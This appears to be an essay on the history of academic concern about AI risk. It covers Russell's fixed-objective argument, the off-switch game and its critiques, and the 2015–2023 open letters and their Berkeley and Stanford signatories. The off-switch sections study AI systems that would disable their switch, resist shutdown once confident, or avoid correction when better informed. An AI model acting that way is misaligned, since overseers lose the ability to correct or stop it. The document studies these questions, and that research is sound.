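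Norbert Wiener had made the same diagnosis in 1960, when he warned that we had better be quite sure of the purpose we put into a machine we cannot interrupt, and the story of King Midas, whose wish was granted literally, is a much older example. Russell added that the fault lay in the field's own definition of its task, which he had taught to a generation of students. He also offered a replacement that researchers could work on without believing in an intelligence explosion or holding any view about dates, since self-driving cars already raise the problem. Burden builds the classic case from two premises, and Russell relies only on the one about goals. He also explains where the bad goals come from.

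Russell's argument about fixed objectives does not show that disaster is likely. A computer scientist could accept every step and still expect engineers to notice and repair the faults long before a machine could resist them. Someone could also doubt that the machines Russell describes are intelligent. David Leslie, reviewing *Human Compatible* in *Nature*, praised its treatment of present misuses of AI but found its account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". He struggled to see any intelligence in one of Russell's examples, a domestic robot that cooks the family cat to feed a hungry child.

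This is partly a dispute about a word. Russell and Norvig use "intelligent" for a machine that is good at achieving its objective. On that definition, a chess machine that blackmails its opponent is neither stupid nor insane, because its only objective was to win. Leslie's complaint is stronger as a prediction. A machine that understands people well enough to outwit them would probably also understand that they are fond of the cat. Russell can answer that understanding a preference does not make a machine act on it, which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Whether the machines people build will understand human preferences without acting on them is an empirical question that a definition of intelligence can't settle.

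### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a short paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, all at Berkeley, is the clearest example of what a computer scientist could do with the concern. It turns a disagreement that had so far relied on informal arguments into a decision problem with a definite solution. Some people held that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself, while Omohundro held that it would resist anyway.

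MIRI had made an earlier attempt in 2015, when Nate Soares and colleagues tried to modify a machine's utility function so that the machine would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that the best this achieved was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, whereas they wanted a machine with a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

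In their game, a robot is considering a plan that is worth U to a human. U may be negative, and the robot knows only how likely its different values are. The robot tries to get as much value as possible for the human. It can carry out the plan without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. In the simplest version, the human knows what the plan is worth to her and never makes a mistake, so she stops it exactly when U is negative.

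Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2.

| The robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.8) | If the plan is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is best, although the robot already thinks the plan is probably good. The general reason takes one line. Waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's probabilities. In every single case max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average therefore cannot be smaller than the average of U or smaller than 0:

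E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. The result is a form of a theorem from decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value, and in this case the information is the human's decision.

The robot must, however, treat her decision as evidence of whether the plan is good. In the example, she presses the switch a fifth of the time. If lightning cut the power equally often and at random, it would be just as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, and waiting for it would be worth only 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. A robot that treated her decisions as equally random would do better to act at once, which is worth 6.

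The advantage of waiting also disappears if the robot is certain. If it assigns probability 1 to U = 10, acting and waiting are both worth 10. A robot unsure whether a plan is worth 5 or 10 also gains nothing by asking, because the human would approve in both cases. The theorem requires the robot to think that the plan could be either good or bad. The fourth edition of the textbook has a looser version, in which a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about their objective.

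Human error matters even more. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 10 × e = 8 − 10e. Acting at once is still worth 6, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.2. With the same stakes but a probability p that the plan is good, where p is more than one half, the condition becomes e < 1 − p. The robot should therefore defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot 99% sure that its plan is good would not defer to a human who errs more than 1% of the time.

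Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car whose only passenger is a small child on the way to preschool. No sensible designer would have that car offer the child a way to turn it off. Their own model of error is subtler than a fixed rate, since their human mostly goes wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

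advantage of waiting = σ² × E[s] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here s is how steeply the human's chance of approving the plan rises with the plan's value, and it serves as a rough measure of her rationality. A correction is any case where she overrules the robot's best guess. The last part of the formula is what the robot would lose if interruptions were random, and the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence have to outweigh that loss.

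The paper shows why designers should not just make robots extremely unsure of themselves. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies gets less done for its owner, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the game

Some of the criticism was that the model was not general enough. The original paper assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human error follows one particular pattern. Tobias Wängberg and colleagues called such assumptions typically unrealistic in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). They worked out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and found that its choice depends on just five statistics. On balance, this strengthened the model. Their work grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that MIRI supported, so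 people in MIRI's circle were now correcting a Berkeley paper's theorems through ordinary academic research.

A more serious objection is that uncertainty makes the robot accept correction only while it has something left to learn from the person correcting it. In the game, the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A real machine could watch her for years, read everything she has written and become nearly certain. On the figures above, a robot that is 99.9% sure would tolerate an error rate of only one in a thousand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Writers on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published much of his later work on alignment, call this the problem of fully updated deference.

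A machine that has correctly learned what people want may still need an off switch. The Berkeley researchers point out that a robot could know a person's preferences perfectly but lack some fact about the world that she has, and so choose something she can see would be disastrous. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), named for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the broader theory behind the game, gives another reason to keep the switch. If programmers make a mistake in the range of preferences the machine considers possible, it can become confident of something false and lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. A car whose designers never considered that passengers might mind motion sickness would interpret every complaint as being about something else. The off switch is supposed to protect people against programmers' mistakes, so Carey's reason seems to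 me the stronger one.

The basic game also assumes that the human can see what the plan is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, considers cases where the machine has information that the human lacks. Even a perfectly rational human may then stop a good plan or approve a bad one, and in some cases the best policy for a machine designed to help her is to avoid being switched off. This result is awkward for people worried about superhuman AI, because such a machine would nearly always have more information than the people supervising it.

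The game has only one human, with a stable utility function, which leaves open whose preferences the machine should learn. Russell and Norvig acknowledge in the fourth edition that people's choices are a poor guide to what they want, and that people may not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group.

The paper also does not explain how to build such a robot. Its authors compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deliberately simple model of many messier situations. Companies generally train today's large language models on text and human feedback, without giving them an explicit set of probabilities over what people might want, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. Still, in a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argued that the standard model would become "progressively untenable" as AI moved into the real world, and again proposed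 machines that are uncertain about their objective.

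## Open letters and principles from 2015 to 2023, and the faculty who signed

Russell's papers and lectures put one professor's name behind the concern, while open letters listed many signatories with their job titles, so a journalist or a trustee could see which experts agreed without reading anything technical. The four most important documents of this kind were three from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, and one from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). FLI published a letter on research priorities in January 2015, a set of principles in 2017 and a call for a six-month pause in March 2023. CAIS published its one-sentence statement on extinction two months after the call for a pause. According to Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, the people behind FLI were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Max Tegmark, a physicist who had written the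 2014 Hawking article with Russell; and three others at American universities.

### The letter on research priorities, January 2015

The first letter came out of a private conference in Puerto Rico at the start of 2015. FLI organised the conference with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Tallinn, a co-founder of both, paid for it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a blog post from CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre. AI researchers and people from other disciplines met there and produced a set of research priorities. Russell wrote these up with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, and FLI attached the result to a short letter.

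The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is optimistic. The signatories called AI's potential benefits huge and thought that even an end to disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". They wanted research on how to get these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", but the letter does not describe any pitfalls. Their only recommendation was more research on making capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", which they explained as getting the systems to do what we want. This is close to the definition of alignment, but the letter includes no forecast of what happens if the research fails, and it does not mention that some signatories feared human extinction.

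The letter mentions the AAAI panel of 2008–09 as a forerunner. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the panel, both signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, AAAI's president at the time. The letter kept the panel's support for research but dropped its reassurance. AAAI's magazine then reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many AAAI Fellows. The magazine had thus published a mild version of an argument that had been hard to get into the field's established venues.

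CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported just over 70 signatories on 11 January. FLI's counter eventually reached 11,251. Most of the names that mattered to other researchers were on the shorter list of prominent signatories, which starts with Russell, where he is identified as co-author of the standard textbook. Norvig, the other co-author, who was at Google, also signed, as did the founders of DeepMind and the three best-known researchers in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

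Russell is the only Berkeley professor on the list of prominent signatories. FLI lists one Stanford computer science professor, Itamar Arel, but he had been a professor at the University of Tennessee, so his Stanford post may have been a visiting one. The list also includes three graduate students, Nick Hay and Paul Christiano from Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt from Stanford. Steinhardt signed the 2023 statement as a Berkeley assistant professor.

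In July 2015 FLI published another open letter, this one against autonomous weapons, which Russell also supported. It concerned machines that people would deliberately use to kill rather than machines that escape human control.

### The Asilomar principles, January 2017

FLI held its next conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017 and had more than 100 attendees, according to Wikipedia's *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. It produced a list of 23 principles, which FLI published for others to sign.

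Most of the principles concern the conduct of research and ordinary questions of ethics, such as privacy, transparency and who benefits. The last few are about the longer term. One is that AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", call for planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. This wording is far more direct about the danger than "pitfalls" was. But it is only one of 23 principles, and the proportionality clause makes it easy to accept, because a researcher who thought the expected impact was close to zero could agree to it and still believe that almost no planning was needed.

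The Future of Life Institute counted AI and robotics researchers separately from other signatories of its *AI Principles*. An early count listed 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, and Wikipedia gives later figures of 1,797 and 3,923. Researchers made up about a third of the signatories in both counts.

Wikipedia mentions Russell and LeCun among the notable signatories of the principles. Russell is the only Berkeley or Stanford computer science professor it mentions. The overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that heads of AI laboratories signed the principles, as did researchers like LeCun who are sceptical of existential risk.

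FLI made use of this breadth in its 2023 letter. It quoted one of the "widely-endorsed" principles, that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and complained that nobody was planning for it with the care the principle required. People who had signed a broad principle in 2017 thus lent some weight to a specific demand six years later, whether or not they agreed with it.

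### The call for a pause, March 2023

The next letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This would cost companies money. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

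Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* reported that FLI had drafted the letter, which is dated 22 March and became widely known about a week later. More than 1,100 people had signed by the night of Tuesday 28 March, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). FLI's counter later showed 31,810 signatures.

The letter presents the danger mostly as a series of questions. The signatories ask whether we should let machines spread propaganda and take over every job, whether to build artificial minds that could one day outsmart and replace people, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter lists loss of control alongside nearer problems and gives no indication of how likely any of them is. The signatories do state directly that AI systems "can pose profound risks to society and humanity, as shown by extensive research". A footnote cites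 twelve works in support, from a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, including *Human Compatible* by Russell, who also signed the letter.

He described the request in milder terms than many readers did, saying there was "a lot of misunderstanding" about the letter (Sharma, 2025). He said that governments move slowly and the technology moves quickly, so a pause on developing and releasing more powerful models would let regulation catch up.

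Signatory lists like this one need to be read with care. On its page for the 2015 signatories, the Future of Life Institute (2016) says it marks a signature as "verified" only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration. Other signatures go through email confirmation, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. In 2023 the first rush of signatures evidently overwhelmed this system, and FLI temporarily stopped updating the list because of "high demand". An early copy of the list for FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* includes several people twice and repeats a retired American senator's biography under a second signatory's name.

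Russell is second on that early list, after Bengio. The other Berkeley computer scientist with a faculty title is Brian Harvey, an emeritus teaching professor. The Stanford professors on the list are James Landay, a full professor who studies how people interact with computers, and Jean-Claude Latombe, an emeritus professor known for his work on robot motion. At least seven Berkeley graduate students also signed, so students outnumber faculty. Frickel and Gross would probably have expected the reverse, since students have more to lose by taking an unpopular position. By 2023, though, a student in Russell's department who signed such a letter was following one of its most senior professors.

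### The statement on extinction, May 2023

CAIS released its 22-word statement on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no policy, gives no date and does not explain how AI might kill everyone.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in a short introduction to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people can find it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A view is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. A researcher who worries about extinction but thinks her colleagues would laugh may speak up once she sees their names on a public list. The statement was therefore openly an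 attempt to gain legitimacy for the concern. Its brevity helped, since each extra sentence would have given someone a reason not to sign.

The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI attracted people who had not signed the pause letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) singled out Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the signatories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. None of the three is on the early list of signatories to the pause letter, and the pause it proposed would have required their companies to stop training larger models.

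By October 2024 the CAIS statement had more than 600 signatories, compared with 31,810 for the pause letter. The two numbers are not directly comparable because FLI let members of the public sign, including an electrician and a retired dermatologist, while CAIS sorts nearly all its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Hinton and Bengio come first. On a copy of the Center for AI Safety page from the day after the release, Dawn Song of Berkeley is sixth and Russell, who had headed FLI's list in 2015, is 22nd.

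### Berkeley and Stanford compared

The table lists the computer science faculty from each university who signed, with their ranks at the time. Only the row for the CAIS statement draws on a complete list. The first two rows cover prominent names and the third covers the pause letter's early signatories, so these rows may leave people out.

| Document | Signatures | Berkeley | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
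| Research priorities, 2015 | Over 70 at first, later 11,251 | Stuart Russell, full professor | Itamar Arel, "Prof.", exact post uncertain |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | 5,720, of whom 1,797 were AI or robotics researchers | Stuart Russell, full professor | None among the notable names |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 1,100 at first, later 31,810 | Stuart Russell, full professor; Brian Harvey, emeritus teaching professor | James Landay, full professor; Jean-Claude Latombe, emeritus |
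| CAIS statement, May 2023 | More than 600 by October 2024 | Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, full professors; Anca Dragan, associate professor; Jacob Steinhardt, assistant professor | Mehran Sahami, professor and department chair; Diyi Yang, assistant professor; Jean-Claude Latombe, emeritus |

Russell appears in every row. At Stanford, only Latombe appears twice, and no one played a role like Russell's. The Berkeley professors who signed the CAIS statement also work closer to the subject. All four study AI or attacks against it, and CAIS classed them as AI scientists. It listed Stanford's Sahami, best known for his work on teaching computer science, among the other notable figures. He probably signed some time after the release, because the 31 May 2023 copy of the list doesn't have his name where it later appears.

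The comparison between the two universities depends heavily on which signatories are counted. Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, signed the CAIS statement as an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson signed from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, and Norvig, by then a fellow at Stanford, signed too. Berkeley's other signatories included a statistician, a physicist and a professor of management. Counting professors from every department, including emeritus ones, Stanford had eleven signatories and Berkeley had eight. Berkeley's reputation for greater concern about AI risk is therefore due to its computer scientists, and largely to Russell.

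The share of AI faculty who signed can only be estimated, because the size of each faculty depends on whether one counts people in statistics, linguistics and engineering who also do AI research. A reasonable rough estimate for 2023, not an official count, is 30 to 50 at each university. On that basis, Berkeley's four signatories were between 8% and 13% of its AI faculty. Yang alone would be 2% or 3% of Stanford's, and adding Sahami would double that. Even at Berkeley, about seven in eight did not sign the shortest and least demanding of the four documents.

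The difference between the departments could easily be chance. If five active AI faculty sign, and each is equally likely to come from either university, a split at least as uneven as four to one will occur 37.5% of the time. The four at Berkeley also did not decide independently of one another. Dragan, for example, had written the off-switch paper with Russell, and colleagues who influence one another tend to produce lopsided counts even when their departments do not otherwise differ.

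Many of the best-known faculty did not sign the CAIS statement. Four of the thirteen people in the table near the start of this account signed it: Russell, Song, Dragan and Steinhardt. The other nine were Pieter Abbeel, Trevor Darrell, Michael Jordan, Jitendra Malik and Alison Gopnik at Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li, Christopher Manning, Percy Liang and Andrew Ng at Stanford. Some of them have publicly rejected the concern, but a professor might agree about the risk and still not sign, for instance because they object to the comparison with nuclear war.

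### From "pitfalls" to "extinction"

Descriptions of the danger became much blunter between 2015 and 2023. The 2015 open letter mentioned "potential pitfalls", and one of the 23 principles published in 2017 mentioned "existential risks". The long open letter of March 2023 included a question about loss of control near the top. The statement released that May was a single sentence about the risk of extinction.

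The 2015 signatories called for research, the 2017 signatories for good conduct, and the March 2023 signatories for companies to pause training more powerful AI systems. The CAIS statement has the most alarming language of the four but contains no specific request. This complicates reading the letters as a record of growing alarm, because organisers can gain signatures by softening the description of the danger, as FLI did in 2015, or the request, as CAIS did.

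The change in wording is also poor evidence that particular people changed their minds. The mild text of the 2015 letter, which referred to "pitfalls", expressed what a broad group could agree on. Russell and Norvig signed it, but they had already written about the possible end of the human race in their 2003 textbook. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also signed, and neither had become less worried.

Comparing the lists gives some idea of whose support the blunter wording lost. Horvitz, Selman, Norvig, Hinton and Bengio signed both the 2015 letter and the CAIS statement. Dietterich signed only the first, as did LeCun, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, and Francesca Rossi, then president of the organisation behind the field's main international conference. Dietterich and Rossi were heading two of the discipline's main bodies when they signed. Those who didn't sign the sentence about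 extinction may have had different reasons, and whether signatures reflect belief is a separate question. But the later statement expressed a much more definite concern, from a somewhat different group of people.

### After May 2023

Later documents returned to specific requests. In October 2023 Russell and Bengio joined Chinese scientists in a statement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads at Berkeley, reproduces it in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The scientists wanted governments to set clear red lines for AI systems and cooperate so they could immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators that their most advanced models would not cross the lines. The scientists also asked leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on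 safety.

In May 2024 *Science* published *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others. The authors included five Berkeley computer scientists (Russell, Song, Dragan, Abbeel and Darrell) but none from Stanford. The paper warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. It argued that governments and companies were doing far too little in response, and again proposed that a third of research budgets go to safety.

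Co-authoring this paper is a stronger endorsement than signing a statement, because co-authors take responsibility for several pages of argument and recommendations. Abbeel and Darrell did not sign the CAIS statement in 2023 but co-authored this paper a year later, so absence from the CAIS list is hard to interpret as scepticism. Including them raises the number of Berkeley AI faculty who had publicly endorsed concern about extreme risk from four to six, or between 12% and 20% on the same rough estimate of the faculty's size.

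In September 2025 Russell also supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that they would never allow. He signed FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* too, which became public that October, although FLI's page dates it 22 September. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting until there is broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support. FLI's counter has since passed 134,000 signatures, more than four times the pause letter's total.

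Russell gave the demand a milder reading than its wording suggests, as he had with the pause letter. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he wrote, as CBS News reported. He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers saw a significant chance of human extinction. His reading is compatible with the wording if one expects the safety conditions to be met fairly soon, but the prohibition would be permanent if they were never met.

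The language has not grown more apocalyptic with every document. In March 2026 FLI published a *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, and the summary on its website warns of AI that replaces people and concentrates power in unaccountable institutions, but does not mention extinction.

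## What a signature shows about the signer's beliefs

A professor may sign a letter or statement on AI risk without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. Two students asked signatories of the pause letter why they had signed it. Readers often treat lists of signatories as polls of expert opinion. *Social proof of existential risks from AGI*, by a contributor to Less Wrong, for example, lists Russell, Hinton and many others as signatories of the CAIS statement. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any task.)

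### Interviews with people who signed the pause letter

In spring 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including interviews with 21 signatories. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they reported that almost none of these people had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and that a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" found in parts of the letter.

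Some signatories disagreed with much more than that. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed the 2015 letter, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong, but expected the main signatories' names to attract public attention. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

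Most of these signatories wanted to get someone's attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he did not think a thousand signatures would change anything by themselves. The signatories all thought AI companies were moving too fast, but they were mostly worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Only a few shared the letter's concern with existential risk. One of them, the software researcher James Koppel, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

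Despite its weaknesses, the study is good evidence that people can sign an alarming letter for reasons that have little to do with its most alarming passages. It is an unreviewed course paper, about three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and Struckman and Kupiec admit to "unabashed sampling bias". None of the contributors whose jobs they list was on the Berkeley or Stanford faculty.

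It is weaker evidence that the signatories dismissed the risk of extinction, because neither of the two questionnaires asked how likely they thought it was. A researcher who put it at 5% but worried more about misinformation could easily have given the same answers as one who put it at zero. MIT News quotes Will Knight's summary in Wired that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". That is fair if the emphasis is on "looming", but some of them may have thought the threat was distant or improbable and still serious.

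Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), talked to Struckman in April about propaganda, careless engineering and systems that optimise the wrong objective. By the end of May he had signed the CAIS statement on extinction.

Russell's own explanations could also mislead readers about his beliefs. Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter* (2023) summarises his reasons as dangers ranging from misinformation to chatbots that encourage people to harm themselves or others. Someone who read only that summary would be unlikely to guess that he had raised the possibility of human extinction in a textbook twenty years earlier.

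Russell's signature also showed more about his beliefs than most did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff consulted experts such as Russell and Bengio when writing the letter, while the other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign.

### The drafter's trade-off

A statement that leaves out claims people might reject attracts more signatories, but their signatures don't show that they accept those claims. The 2015 letter and the CAIS statement differ greatly in what they leave out.

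| Someone who believes that... | Could they sign the 2015 letter? | Could they sign the CAIS statement? |
|---|---|---|
| AI could never cause human extinction | Yes, if they want AI to be reliable and useful | Not consistently |
| Extinction is possible, but present harms should come first | Yes | Only if extinction is still a "global priority" |
| There is a 1% chance of extinction, which is worth reducing | Yes | Yes |
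| There is a 50% chance of extinction | Yes | Yes |
| Governments should not regulate AI | Yes | Yes, if they favour some other remedy |

A signatory of the 2015 letter had to accept that AI's influence would probably grow, that research on making it "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and that researchers could start this work now. An engineer who worried only about self-driving cars crashing could have agreed to all of this. The CAIS signatories had to accept that AI poses some risk of extinction, that people can reduce it, and that doing so should be a global priority. They did not have to say how large the risk is, or that it is as large as the risk from nuclear war.

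The publicity could easily suggest that the signers had endorsed a claim about the size of the risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is headed "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", but the sentence they signed is about priorities.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google signed the 2015 letter and later co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay that responds to the CAIS statement and argues against the focus on extinction. He could have done both without changing his mind.

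How much a signature shows about the signer's beliefs depends on the statement's wording. As a hypothetical example, suppose a department has 40 AI researchers, 10 of whom think the risk of catastrophe is substantial. If 9 of those 10 and 24 of the other 30 sign a mild letter, 27% of its 33 signatories are worried about the risk, barely more than the 25% in the department as a whole. If 6 of the worried researchers and 3 of the others sign a blunt statement, it gets only 9 signatures, but two thirds of them come from worried researchers. Goldman's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, for signing the mild letter and 0.6/0.1, or 6, for signing the blunt statement.

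The trade-off applies to a fixed group of people who receive the same invitation, so the mildest text does not always get the most signatures. FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence makes a much stronger demand than the 2015 letter, but it has far more signatures because FLI opened it to the public and recruited well beyond AI research. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls its signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and mentions religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right.

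A narrow request can also attract people who would lose from a broader one. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anca Dragan, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. An employee who signed it may think a slowdown is urgent, or only that the option would be useful.

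### A signatory who did not believe in extinction

The table is based on the assumption that people read what they sign and mean it. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed the CAIS statement and soon afterwards wrote something close to a retraction on his blog. He said he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (October 2023) describes the people who fear that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone as a separate camp: "these people are serious, and they mean the words they use".

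Schneier's case makes it harder to infer beliefs from a list of signatures. The statement is a single sentence with "extinction" as its fifth word, so signers had less to overlook than in a longer text. Schneier was unusual in correcting the record publicly, and others who signed with similar reservations may not have done so.

Russell, by contrast, said the requests in the letters he signed were milder than critics supposed, but he did not back away from the concern itself. FLI acknowledged in its FAQs that some signatories of the pause letter had hedged, but said it did not expect everyone to agree with it "a hundred percent".

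### False names on the pause letter

Some of the people on the pause letter's early list had not signed it. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Sam Altman and Bill Gates had appeared near the top before the press embargo ended, so Altman seemed to be calling on his own company to stop training its next model. The list also included the rapper Ja Rule. Anthony Aguirre of FLI confirmed to the outlet that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake.

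On launch day, readers of the Less Wrong thread *FLI open letter* found an entry in the list of signatories for Xi Jinping, president of the "Poeple's Republic of China". They also found Yann LeCun's name, although he had signed only in 2015 and not this time. He said on Twitter that he did not support the letter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'*. One commenter in the thread suggested checking prominent people's emails, and thought keeping readers' trust was worth a delay of 6 to 48 hours.

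FLI explained that someone had shared the letter on social media before its embargo ended and that people had then added names maliciously. It improved its checks and said that "all signatories that appear on top of the list are genuine", but that assurance does not cover names further down. Struckman and Kupiec put the total at more than 50,000 signatures that spring, well above the count FLI later published. Their figure probably included signatures that FLI had not yet checked.

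Xi's name was bound to attract suspicion, but a false entry for a little-known professor could stay on the list much longer, so an early copy is only moderate evidence that any particular academic signed. Two months later, CAIS avoided most of this problem by confirming signatories by email or personal contact. It also had fewer names to check. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Statement on AI Extinction*, a signatory of the pause letter thought that focusing on public figures made verification quicker, and that one simple sentence made a broad coalition easier to assemble. CAIS's checks could not have caught Schneier's misreading, because they only confirmed who signed, and his signature was genuine.

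### Why people who share the concern may not sign

A missing signature does not necessarily mean that someone is unconcerned about AI risk. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told the New York Times that many people in AI privately held such concerns and that even their colleagues thought there were only "a handful of doomers". He was promoting a list of signatures at the time, so he had a motive to believe this.

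The evidence from Berkeley gives him some support, though. Of the six AI professors there who had endorsed concern about extreme risks by 2024, only Russell is on the early list for the pause letter, so anyone who used that list to find the worried professors would have missed the other five. Some may have become worried later, but Song, Dragan and Steinhardt signed the CAIS statement about two months after the pause letter, a short time for all three to have changed their minds.

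The call for a pause put some people off. Altman complained that the pause letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and then signed the statement on extinction, which did not call for one. He also had a commercial reason to prefer the statement.

Others objected to the letter's organiser, FLI. Elon Musk co-signed the pause letter, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described his foundation as a major donor to FLI. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres accused longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, of creating the race they now feared by promoting AGI as humanity's saviour. A professor could worry about extinction and still not want to appear beside Musk or support a group with that reputation.

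The CAIS statement proposed no policy, but some people would not sign it because they disagreed with its ranking of priorities. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Someone who mainly feared that a government or company would use AI to cause a catastrophe might agree with them and decline to sign. In the invented department above, 4 of the 31 researchers who did not sign the blunt statement were worried.

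### Evidence beyond a signature

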